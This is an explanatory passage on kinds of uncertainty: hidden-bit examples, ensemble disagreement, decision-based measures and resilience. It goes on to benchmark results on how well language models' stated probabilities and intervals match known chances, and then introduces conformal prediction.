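Physics may limit this argument. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, contrast a die roll, which someone with enough microscopic information could predict, with radioactive decay, which standard quantum mechanics treats as inherently random, so that no richer model would make it predictable. When a fishery model treats a cod's death as random, that randomness is much more like the die roll's.

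Alamri and colleagues report that Sale and co-authors still defended the distinction in 2026, arguing that it was always relative to a stated set-up and that its apparent failures come from particular formulas. *It's all in your head* (2026) makes the subjectivist case that a single kind of probability, a rational degree of belief, describes both chance and ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that this is enough for someone who has to decide immediately, but point out that people can often postpone a decision or look for more information first, and then it matters whether the information exists.

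### A hidden bit

Even with a fixed model, "more data" can mean different things. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the difference can be total, using an example small enough to check by hand.

Someone tosses a fair coin once and hides the result, J. Observations can come from two regions. In region 0, every observation is a fresh coin toss, independent of J. In region 1, every observation equals J. All the training data come from region 0, and the forecaster has to predict an observation in region 1.

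The forecaster starts with one bit of uncertainty and still has one bit after a million observations from region 0, because those tosses carry no information about J. Anyone who knew J would know the answer, so the entropy formula gives an aleatoric term of 0 and an epistemic term of 1 bit. A common definition of epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data would remove, but here that depends on the data, since more observations from region 0 remove none of it and one observation from region 1 removes all of it.

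The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty therefore contradicts the usual definition. A defender could reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some kind of data. Young answers that this makes reducibility depend on which data people can collect, and that working systems rely on the narrower meaning anyway. For example, some programs respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source.

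Before the proof, Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* that where uncertainty comes from and whether anyone can reduce it are separate questions. For instance, when people label the same text differently, the disagreement looks like noise in the data, but clearer instructions might reduce it.

Young arrives at three classes of uncertainty, which a lake can illustrate. Suppose an ecologist has monitored the plants in a shallow lake for thirty calm years and wants to know whether they would grow back if a storm tore them out. Suppose also that plant cover in calm years varies in the same way whether or not the plants could recover.

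| Class | Example in the lake | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Chance variation in next year's plant cover | Nothing, within the chosen model |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | The average plant cover in calm years | More years of the same monitoring |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Whether the plants recover after a storm | Clearing an experimental plot and watching it |

Thirty more calm years would give a better average but no information about how the plants recover, while clearing a plot might show this in a few seasons. The difference would probably be smaller in a real lake, because small natural disturbances may give some hint of how the plants recover, and plants around a cleared plot can recolonise it, which could not happen if a storm had stripped the entire lake.

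A long enough record would include a storm. But if the chance of a storm in any given year is 1%, twenty years of monitoring have an 82% chance of including none, and it takes 69 years to reach an even chance of seeing one. Young proves more generally that n observations are almost useless unless the share that comes from the informative region is at least about 1/n.

Even noisy observations from region 1 can quickly reduce epistemic uncertainty. If they match J only 90% of the time, the forecaster's one bit of uncertainty is 0.47 bits aleatoric and 0.53 bits epistemic. Data from region 0 still reduce neither part, but ten observations from region 1 bring the epistemic part below 0.01 bits on average and leave the aleatoric part unchanged.

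Virologists face a similar problem with new variants that grow equally fast at first but settle at different shares of cases. Sequencing more samples from the early rise is like sampling region 0, whereas testing cross-immunity in the laboratory is closer to sampling region 1.

New data can even move uncertainty between the classes. Suppose a forecaster has to predict coin A, and both A and an unrelated coin B are fair and hidden. Knowing B would not help, so if B is θ in the formula, the whole bit of uncertainty about A is aleatoric. A sensor then reveals whether the two coins match, but not how either landed. The forecast is still 50%, but looking at B would now reveal A, so the whole bit has become epistemic. The sensor reading would look worthless if judged only by its effect on the forecast, but it made B useful for predicting A.

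### Why agreement among models proves little

It would help if an AI system could detect when its uncertainty is mechanism-reducible. The usual method is to train an ensemble, a set of similar models started from different random values, and treat their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Young tested this on the noisy version of the puzzle with ensembles of eight small neural networks. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but disagreement within the ensembles fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end.

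The networks agreed because training pushed them all towards 50%, the best forecast when J is unknown. In an ensemble that represented the rival hypotheses, half the members would have forecast 10% and half 90%, and their disagreement would have matched the true value.

This collapse applies to models trained across many related problems, which Young takes to include models that learn a task from examples in their input. When engineers instead train an ensemble once on a single dataset, the disagreement among its members can depend on the size of their random starting values. In the linear models Young analyses, doubling that size quadruples the variance of the predictions but adds no information about the world.

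Calibration tests don't detect the problem either. Across many puzzles of this sort, a forecaster who always says 50% is right about the frequency. The record of forecasts and outcomes would not show that checking region 1 once could have made the forecasts much better.

The experiment used a toy problem, and real ensembles fall somewhere between Young's two cases. The proof concerns models that differ only in their random starts. If ecologists build an ensemble from different theories of how a lake works, its members' predictions might well stay different. But if ten copies of one language model agree about the lake, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is known.

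Evidence from larger networks suggests that the two measures are hard to separate in practice. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites a comparison of many methods by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. A system that reports both may in effect be reporting the same thing twice.

### Starting from the decision

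Bickford Smith and colleagues propose an alternative in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that starts from a decision and the loss each outcome would bring. They define uncertainty as the loss the decision-maker expects after choosing the best available action. This is the variance when the decision is to name a single number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the decision is to state a probability and the loss is logarithmic.

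Suppose closing the cod fishery costs $20 million. Leaving it open costs $100 million if the stock falls below its limit and nothing otherwise. If the risk of that fall is 30%, leaving the fishery open has an expected cost of $30 million, so the manager closes it at a cost of $20 million.

Now suppose that research could show which of the two cod models is right. If the models give 10% and 50%, the manager would open the fishery if the 10% model is right, at an expected cost of $10 million, and close it if the 50% model is right, at $20 million. The average is $15 million, compared with $20 million without the research, so $5 million of the uncertainty is reducible. If the models give 25% and 35%, the manager would close the fishery whichever is right. The research would still reduce the entropy slightly, but it wouldn't lower the expected cost, so none of the uncertainty that matters to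 the manager is reducible.

The answer also depends on the costs. If closing the fishery cost $60 million, the manager would leave it open at 10%, 30% or 50%, and even the more informative research would be worth nothing for this decision.

More generally, Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the loss function, the method of learning from data and the policy for collecting data determine how much uncertainty is reducible. Young's two regions relate to the policy. The strict version of the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty assumes infinitely many new observations, which nobody has, so they advise estimating the value of a particular finite batch instead. They treat the mutual information in the entropy formula as one estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty, and often a bad one when data are scarce.

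The scheme has practical difficulties. A forecaster has to simulate data to estimate their value before collecting them, usually with the same model whose errors are in doubt. Alamri and colleagues add that the scheme covers reductions in uncertainty from new data but not from a richer model. An AI system answering a member of the public also rarely knows what the person stands to lose.

The system can, however, ask the user for more information, which is the main concern of Kirchhof and colleagues. Suppose a user asks whether "the cod" will be below their limit, without naming a stock or a year. The uncertainty looks irreducible from those words alone, but one follow-up question could remove most of it, since the 3Ps stock is almost certainly below its limit and northern cod will probably stay above theirs. Whether to call such uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic depends on whether the system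 will ask. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of real Google queries were ambiguous in some way.

They want researchers to focus on incomplete questions, on follow-up questions, and on answers that explain which possibilities remain and what would decide between them. They would keep the old terms for some purposes, such as choosing training data, if writers define them. This focus seems right for conversations, but it addresses only the uncertainty that the user can resolve, and no user can tell the system how many capelin there will be in 2030.

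### When nobody can justify the probabilities

All these calculations need a probability for each candidate model. Young's forecaster has these probabilities because the hidden coin is known to be fair. The ecologist at the lake has no similar basis for assigning them. One expert might put the chance of recovery at 20% and another at 70%, and neither could show that the other is wrong. Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on, or justify, the model or the probabilities.

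In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, repeated tosses of one coin yield a good estimate of its bias, with a range around it. But if somebody may secretly swap the coin, or if a new outcome such as "invalid toss" may appear, the range is no longer clearly justified. A forecaster could in principle assign probabilities to every type of model that might apply, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman doubt that this is feasible. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes ordinary epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about quantities "inside the frame" of an analysis, and treats uncertainty about what lies outside the frame as another kind. A model's prediction interval doesn't widen to allow for a process that the model leaves out.

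Deep uncertainty and irreducible uncertainty can occur separately. Uncertainty about the next toss of a fair coin is irreducible for anyone who can only watch more tosses, but it isn't deep, because everyone agrees on the probability. Recovery in the lake may be deeply uncertain today, but one experiment could make it fairly clear. The future of the 3Ps cod is deeply uncertain because government scientists could not trust their model's projections, though a better model might change that. Until then, forecasters can describe scenarios without attaching probabilities to them.

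### Two ways to be at fifty per cent

A forecaster may give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads because they know it is fair, or because they know nothing about it. If they know nothing, the 50% is an average over the coin's possible biases, so the reported probability is the same in both cases. The two forecasts differ in resilience, which is how little a stated probability would move if specified new evidence arrived.

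The table shows what happens to three coins after a single toss lands heads. In each case the forecaster starts at 50%.

| What the forecaster knows | Epistemic uncertainty (bits) | Chance of heads after one head |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0 | 50% |
| Every bias is equally likely | 0.28 | 67% |
| It has two heads or two tails, with equal chances | 1 | 100% |

Kirchhof and colleagues describe a dispute over the coin with two identical faces. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the possible models say it is at its maximum here, because one model gives heads a 100% chance and the other 0%. Researchers who define it by the number of models still possible say it is close to its minimum, because only two remain. Resilience avoids this dispute, because everyone agrees that one toss would move the forecast from 50% to either 0% or 100%.

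For a single bet on the next toss, the three forecasts are equally good. They differ for someone who can pay to see a toss first. That person should pay nothing if the coin is fair, and perhaps a good deal if it has two identical faces. Similarly, a manager told "30%" would benefit from knowing whether finding out which of the two cod models is right would move the figure to 10% or 50%, or only to 25% or 35%.

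A forecast's resilience is always relative to particular evidence. In Young's puzzle, the 50% forecast is perfectly resilient to data from region 0 but not at all resilient to data from region 1. An AI system that tested its forecast only against more data of the kind it already had would find the forecast very stable, and might mistake ignorance for a known chance.

### What a claim of irreducibility has to name

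A claim that uncertainty is irreducible has to specify the quantity, the time horizon, the model and the kind of data. The flour beetles that spread so unevenly through identical landscapes are an example. If a model treats the founders as alike and attributes births, deaths and movements to chance, it would be defensible to claim that observing more such landscapes would do little to narrow the forecast of how far one new population will spread in 13 generations.

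Changing any of the four can make the claim false. If the quantity is the average spread across all landscapes, every additional landscape improves the estimate. If the horizon is one generation, the range of possible outcomes is much smaller. A model that allowed for inherited differences in how well beetles disperse might explain some of what looked like chance, if someone measured those differences in the founders. Counting the new population itself at generation ten would greatly improve the forecast for generation thirteen.

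An AI system could tell the manager that, with a model like the government's, one more annual cod survey would probably do little to reduce uncertainty about whether northern cod will be below its limit in 2031, but research into what drives capelin numbers might do more.

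## Do language models' stated probabilities match known chances?

An AI system's stated probabilities are only useful if they are close to the real chances. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, will put a percentage on almost any event if asked. To check that percentage, a researcher has to know the true chance, but most tests of language models use questions whose answers are already certain.

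### Questions with one right answer

The question of what people with type 1 diabetes lack has one undisputed answer, insulin. If a model gives that answer a 70% probability, the missing 30 points reflect only gaps in the model's knowledge. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the question of which drug someone with type 2 diabetes should take. Several answers are correct, some more often than others, so a perfect forecaster would divide its probability among them.

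Let p* be the true distribution over the answers and p the model's. Under the logarithmic score, the model's expected loss is

H(p*) + KL(p*‖p).

H(p*) is the entropy of the true distribution, which the model cannot change. KL(p*‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. (The Brier score splits in the same way.) If only one answer is right, H(p*) is 0, and the divergence is −log of the probability the model gave that answer.

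When a question has only one right answer, a model that spreads its probability over many answers can't have given much to the right one. Tomov and colleagues prove that a wide spread then guarantees a large error, and that a narrow spread makes a small error likely if the model does well on average. Many measures of a model's uncertainty rely on this link, but it doesn't hold when the answer depends on chance. Suppose a model gives each of two answers 50%. Its error is zero if both are equally likely, but one bit if one of them is certain. No calculation based only on the model's probabilities can distinguish these cases.

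Ensembles have the same problem. Young's networks made similar predictions despite their lack of knowledge. Tomov and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which each member assigns all its probability to a different answer, but the average of their forecasts is exactly right.

One study used questions with several correct answers, such as naming one princess in the film *Frozen*, and estimated the true distribution from how often each answer occurs in a body of text. Elsa came up 188 times and Anna 91, so a perfect model would give Elsa 67%. On such questions, the usual uncertainty measures did little better than random guessing. This is good evidence against the measures but weaker evidence about how models handle chance, because the 67% describes what people write about a film, not the odds of an event.

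In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots (versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) and human volunteers to predict American football games and Oscar winners, which involve real chance. They also asked both groups trivia questions, where the only uncertainty is ignorance. Both the chatbots and the people tended to be overconfident. But each game takes place only once, so its result cannot show what the true chance was.

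### Guessing when people die

Actuaries know quite well what share of 80-year-old men will reach 90, though they can't say which ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used this knowledge to build a test called LifeEval. Each of its 808 questions gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

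The true probability comes from life tables published by the US Social Security Administration. These give q_i, the chance that someone who reaches age i will die at that age. For a person who has reached age a, the chance of living to age i is

S_i = (1 − q_a)(1 − q_(a+1)) … (1 − q_(i−1)),

and the chance of dying at age i is S_i × q_i. Adding up these chances for every age within the permitted distance of the guess gives the probability that the guess is close enough. The best guess is the one that makes this sum largest. Averaged over all the questions, the best guesses have a 56.8% chance of success, so a model that had memorised the tables would still fail about 43% of the time.

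| Model | Marketed as | Score (%) | Average confidence (%) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5 | 53.1 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0 | 49.8 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4 | 57.2 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8 | 53.4 | 0.09 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2 | 54.1 | 0.19 |
| *Average, reasoning models* | | 54.2 | 53.5 | 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0 | 79.8 | 1.00 |
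| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3 | 63.7 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8 | 63.6 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5 | 59.8 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5 | 72.0 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4 | 59.9 | 0.94 |
| *Average, chat models* | | 52.8 | 66.5 | 0.73 |

The slope measures how much a model's overconfidence grows as the questions get harder. It is 0 if confidence falls exactly as much as the best achievable score, and about 1 if confidence doesn't fall at all.

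All the models except the smallest Llama scored within four points of the best possible score for their guesses, but the chat models misjudged how good those guesses were. Claude Haiku 3 guessed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed whether a guess had to be within 1 year of the truth or within 20.

Averages can match because errors cancel, so the correlation between stated confidence and true probability is more informative. It averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and 0.48 for the chat models. The reasoning models also rounded less often, with multiples of 5% making up 61% of their stated confidences, compared with 91% for the chat models. These differences may not be due entirely to reasoning, since the models in the two groups also differ in size and age.

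When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they were underconfident, with average confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard–easy effect. It can occur without vanity or wishful thinking, because if confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does and be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The same model could therefore look overconfident, underconfident or perfectly calibrated on average, depending on the mix of questions in the test. Questions about a complex system several years ahead are mostly hard, so a model with this fault will usually be overconfident about them.

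The models may have seen the life tables in training. Michael and colleagues argue that this would raise both accuracy and confidence, and so would not spoil the comparison between them, but it does limit what the good results mean. A period life table also applies one year's death rates to a whole lifetime, so the chances are known only if the rates stay as they were in 2022. LifeEval therefore shows that some 2025 models could report irreducible chance accurately when the rates were fixed and widely published, which is much easier than forecasting a fish stock.

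### Running the same world a thousand times

Nobody can return northern cod to 2026 and see what else might have happened. With a computer simulation, this is easy. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, ran simulated worlds up to a certain moment, saved their complete state and wrote a text report on each. Language models read the report and forecast what would happen next. The researchers then restarted each world from its saved state 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster struck a city in 15 of the 1,000 replays, they took its true chance to be 1.5%. (With that many replays, the estimate is typically off by about 0.4 points.)

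This removes luck from the scoring, because the researchers can compare each forecast f directly with the true chance q. They report the excess score, the part of the expected loss that a better forecast would have avoided, which is (f − q)² for the Brier score. For rare events they use the logarithmic score instead, where the excess is

q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f)).

If an event has a 2% chance, forecasts of 0.1% and 3.9% have the same excess Brier score because both are off by 1.9 percentage points. Their excess logarithmic scores are 0.059 bits for the 0.1% forecast and 0.008 bits for the 3.9% forecast. The logarithmic score therefore penalizes treating a 1-in-50 risk as 1 in 1,000 about seven times as much as roughly doubling it, which is closer to how most people would judge the two mistakes.

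Lee and colleagues tested 24 models. The most capable were Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, followed by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The panel also included older, less capable models such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Scout. The models ran at their lowest reasoning setting where the researchers could choose one, but four had a small fixed reasoning budget and another four offered no control. The models' only source of information was the report. The results therefore measure quick answers by single models, and models released since then may do better.

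The rare events came mostly from Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, in which fires, floods and other disasters strike partly at random. Across 940 questions, the average true chance was 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. No model did better than a fixed forecast of 5% for every event. That benchmark has an unfair advantage, because whoever set it knew that none of the events had a chance above 5%. A fairer benchmark is how often the same event happened in the other cities, and 16 of the 24 models beat it. In Freeciv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete, the average true chance of the rare events was 2%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%.

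Some of this overestimation was inevitable because the models read only a summary of the saved state, while the replays start from the complete state. Suppose two cities have identical summaries, but one has a 2% chance of a disaster and the other 20%. An ideal reader would give both 11%. The researchers chose the set of rare events by true chance, so only the first city's question would be included, and the ideal reader's estimate for it would be far too high. But in Micropolis, more capable models overestimated less from the same reports, so the missing information can't explain all of the overestimation.

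On Freeciv questions with true chances between 5% and 95%, every model instead forecast too low on average. Their forecasts correlated only weakly with the true chances (0.19 overall and 0.27 for the best model). Using the average frequency from other Freeciv games as the forecast gave a correlation of 0.47 and beat every model. The models hadn't seen those games, so the gap partly reflects the value of having a record of similar cases.

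More reasoning might have helped. Lee and colleagues raised the reasoning level of seven of the models by one step and gave them 200 of these questions. Five improved, but all seven still did worse than a forecaster who always says 50%. The test was small, it also changed how the questions were grouped, and the new reasoning level was still far below the highest setting.

The models also gave ranges for quantities such as a civilisation's population or number of cities. Ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain 90% of the outcomes, but these contained between 22% and 77%. The ranges may have been too narrow, but they were clearly also too low, because most of the quantities grew strongly after the snapshot and the models forecast too little growth. Adding the average growth from other games to the value at the snapshot gave a far better forecast than any model's.

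Another Freeciv experiment is relevant to resilience, which depends on how much new evidence should move a probability. After a model made a forecast, the researchers told it one true fact about the next 30 turns, for example that a civilisation had lost three cities, and asked again. Where the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they judged how far to move so poorly that, on average, the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. If this holds more widely, an AI system asked what would change its forecast might name the right evidence but misjudge how much difference it would make.

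### Vaccines, equations and measles

The epidemic simulations are closer to questions that people really ask. Starsim, a disease model, simulates 5,000 people who each have about six contacts a day and, once infected, stay infectious for ten days on average. The four test epidemics differed only in the chance that a contact passes on the infection. At 4%, each early case infects about 6 × 0.04 × 10 = 2.4 others. Across the four epidemics, this number ranged from 1.8 to 3.9. The language models received a report on the first 20 days and forecast how many more people would become infected by day 40 and day 60.

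In some versions, 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21 that cut the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. Twenty-three models completed this part, and all beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, so they clearly took it into account. More capable models did better, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. The average excess error was still 153 people at day 40 and 191 at day 60. Errors were smallest at 90% coverage, probably because the epidemic had nearly stopped, which left little room for error. These scores measure the forecast of the whole epidemic, so a model could score badly by misjudging how the disease spreads even if it judged the vaccine's effect correctly.

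For the epidemics without vaccination, Lee and colleagues compared the models with a textbook equation. Let S be the number of people who can still catch the disease, I the number infectious, N the population and b the daily contacts multiplied by the chance of infection per contact. Then

dS/dt = −bSI/N and dI/dt = bSI/N − I/10.

The first equation moves people out of the susceptible group as they meet infectious people. The second adds them to the infectious group and removes a tenth of that group each day as people recover. A computer can solve these equations in a fraction of a second, starting from the numbers for day 20. Only 7 of the 24 models beat it, and most of those were among the most capable.

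Poor forecasts are harder to excuse here than in the Freeciv comparisons. The equation used only numbers in the report, so the other 17 models had everything they needed to forecast better. This also suggests an easy improvement, since many language models can write and run a short program, which would let them report the equation's forecast instead of their own impression. However, the test epidemics suit the equation unusually well because the simulated people never change their behaviour when they hear that infections are rising.

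To test whether the errors carry over to real epidemics, the researchers used measles counts from US states, covering 1,339 state seasons between 1928 and 1962. They looked at the 75th percentile of each forecast, which outcomes should exceed only 25% of the time. In Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 56% of the time. For measles, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded it 82% of the time on average across 28 models, and more than 25% of the time for every model. Neighbouring states often have bad years together, so the data provide less independent evidence than 1,339 separate seasons would, but that could hardly explain a gap of 57 percentage points.

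The true chance for any one measles season is unknown, so this check measures calibration over many seasons, while the simulations measure the error in each forecast. The measles forecasts were still worryingly low. A hospital that prepared for the models' 75th percentile would have expected to be short of beds in one season out of four, but would have been short in four out of five.

### Ranges for numbers in the news

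Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) tested a much wider set of subjects in *QuantSightBench* and found that models' ranges were too narrow or badly placed. They asked 11 models for 90% prediction intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news stories between September 2025 and January 2026, and let the models search about 320,000 articles first. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, at 79.1%, which means its intervals missed the correct answer about twice as often as they should have. Grok 4 followed at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 73.6%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%.

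The models widened their intervals on questions where their estimates were further off, but not enough. Some models also gave wide intervals that still missed the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals, for example, covered 68% of the outcomes and scored rather badly on a measure that penalises both width and misses.

When the prompt asked for an interval without specifying 90%, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who just asks an AI system for "a range" may therefore get one that misses about a third of the time, with no indication of what probability the range was meant to cover.

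In a version of the test where the models received background information but could not search, more reasoning effort had mixed effects. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 65% coverage at the lowest setting to 73% at the highest, while GPT-5.1 stayed between 76% and 78% at all settings. The low settings in ForecastBench-Sim may therefore have reduced some models' coverage, but these figures give no reason to expect that the highest setting would bring them to 90%.

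Coverage was also worse for larger numbers. Most models covered more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. The size of the number is probably not the whole cause, because it depends on the unit. Northern cod's 542,000 tonnes, for example, is only 542 when measured in thousands of tonnes. Questions with large answers may simply be harder.

The questions in QuantSightBench mix uncertainty due to chance with uncertainty due to missing information. One sample question asks how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 in the crash of an Air India flight, which a model could answer mostly by finding the right article. Others, such as the size of a year's silver shortage, depend on many people's decisions. Only 7% of the questions concern science, health or the environment. The results show that the models' stated 90% is too high for questions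 of this general kind, but they can't establish how much of the shortfall comes from underestimating chance.

A model can give rare events too much probability and also give ranges that leave out too many outcomes, even though these seem like opposite mistakes. A yes-or-no question specifies the event, and a model that can't reliably tell 1% from 10% may give a figure that looks modest but is too high. A request for a range doesn't specify the extreme outcomes, so the model has to allow for them itself. Anyone who relies on a model's probabilities for a rare collapse could test for this by also asking for a range and checking whether the two answers agree.

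### Level with the professionals

All this seems to conflict with the results of forecasting tournaments, where AI systems did remarkably well in 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest called FutureEval in which a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, answers the same questions as ten professional forecasters. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the professionals did better.

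| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% lower. The gap of 2025 has closed, and the summer difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That doesn't prove the two teams are equal, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

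ForecastBench, another contest, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the superforecasters' median forecast. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them, and that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

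Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are much of what makes them good. It also points out that earlier forecasts by GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had seen, and that nobody has checked whether the leading systems mostly copy the market too. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but these are fair objections to ForecastBench. They apply much less to FutureEval, where the professionals make fresh forecasts each season and can discuss them with one another.

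The tournament results and the test results can both be right, mainly because a tournament compares AI forecasters with people, while ForecastBench-Sim compares them with the true chance. Given an event's true chance, the expected FutureEval score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the difference between the humans' and the bots' excess scores (humans' minus bots', in natural logarithms). The irreducible part is the same for both teams and cancels out. A score near zero therefore means that the bots and the professionals were about equally far from the truth, but it doesn't show how far. For example, if an event has a 2% chance and both teams say 10%, the score is zero.

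This matters most for rare events. If a tournament asked a hundred questions about events with a 1.5% chance, only one or two of the events would happen, too few to tell a forecaster who says 1.5% from one who says 4%. Tournaments of this size can hardly detect the overestimation that the simulations found.

The systems also differ. ForecastBench-Sim gave a single model a short report and little time to reason, often with 50 questions in one prompt. The best tournament entries search the web and combine many forecasts. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) is by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen and who doubted a year earlier that language models could compete. He thinks their main advantage is how much research they can do, which lets them base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before. On the Freeciv questions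 with chances between 5% and 95%, the frequencies from other games, which the models could not look up, beat every model. De Neufville also reports that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident and sometimes apply probability incorrectly, as people do.

Search can't be the whole explanation, because the models in QuantSightBench could also search and their intervals still missed the correct answer too often. But that test had no human forecasters, and people's intervals might have been no better. In the spring season of FutureEval, the bots outscored the professionals on numerical questions by 3.5 points, but there were fewer than 30 such questions, so this could easily be luck.

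The two kinds of test agree on which models are better. Lee and colleagues' ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with FutureEval's, though only 0.37 with ForecastBench's. Much of the agreement may reflect general ability, since their scores also had a correlation of 0.86 with a broad index of model capability. Either way, these results suggest that the errors in the simulations will shrink as models improve.

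If an AI system has read the government's cod assessment, it can repeat the 3% chance for 2029, much as a tournament entry can start from a market price or a historical frequency. No published figure exists for 2031. If the system estimates one itself, it is in much the same position as the models that read a page about a simulated city, and the manager should not trust its percentage or range without a record of how such forecasts have turned out.

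## Keeping prediction intervals honest when the system changes

Conformal prediction uses a forecaster's past errors to set prediction intervals with a guaranteed average coverage. It works with any forecasting model, good or bad, but the guarantee assumes that the next error will resemble the old ones. In an economy or a fishery, that assumption can fail when people most need a forecast.

### An interval from nineteen errors

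Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered the method in the early 2000s, according to Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. The simplest version is split conformal prediction, so called because the forecaster splits the data, using one part to fit the model and the other to measure its errors. Suppose an economist wants a 90% interval for next year's inflation:

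1. Fit a model to older data, then leave it unchanged.
2. Use it to forecast 19 other years that played no part in the fitting, and write down the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply the desired coverage by one more than the number of errors, rounding up if necessary. Here 0.9 × 20 = 18.
5. Take the 18th smallest error, and add it to and subtract it from the new forecast.

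If the 18th smallest error is 1.4 percentage points and the forecast is 3.0%, the interval runs from 1.6% to 4.4%.

This works because, if nothing sets next year apart from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the 19 known errors. Inflation falls inside the interval if the new error takes one of the first 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

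The argument needs no bell curve and no faith in the model. A bad model makes large errors and so gets wide intervals. The argument does need exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the observations carries no information. In general, if α is the share of misses the forecaster will accept and there are n past errors,

1 − α ≤ P(outcome falls inside the interval) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit also assumes that no two errors are exactly equal.

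The method is of little use for rare events. For a 99% interval, 0.99 × (n + 1) can't be larger than n, so the economist needs at least 99 past errors. With fewer, the calculation requires an error larger than any on record, and only an infinitely wide interval keeps the guarantee. With exactly 99, the interval's half-width is the largest error so far, so a single unusual year determines it. Nineteen annual errors allow at most a 95% interval. Monthly forecasts would supply 99 errors in a little over eight years, but those years might not include a crisis.

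The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 19 errors the economist might have collected. Some sets happen to contain mostly small errors. If the errors are independent, about one economist in twelve would get an interval that covers less than 80% of later outcomes.

### Ninety per cent on average

Prediction intervals can have exactly the right coverage overall and still fail in every crisis. Suppose that monthly inflation forecasts are off by less than 1 point in normal months, and by 1 to 3 points in the one month in ten when oil prices swing sharply. Given a long record and a 90% coverage target, split conformal prediction produces an interval of ±1 point. This interval meets the target because it covers every normal month, but it misses every volatile one.

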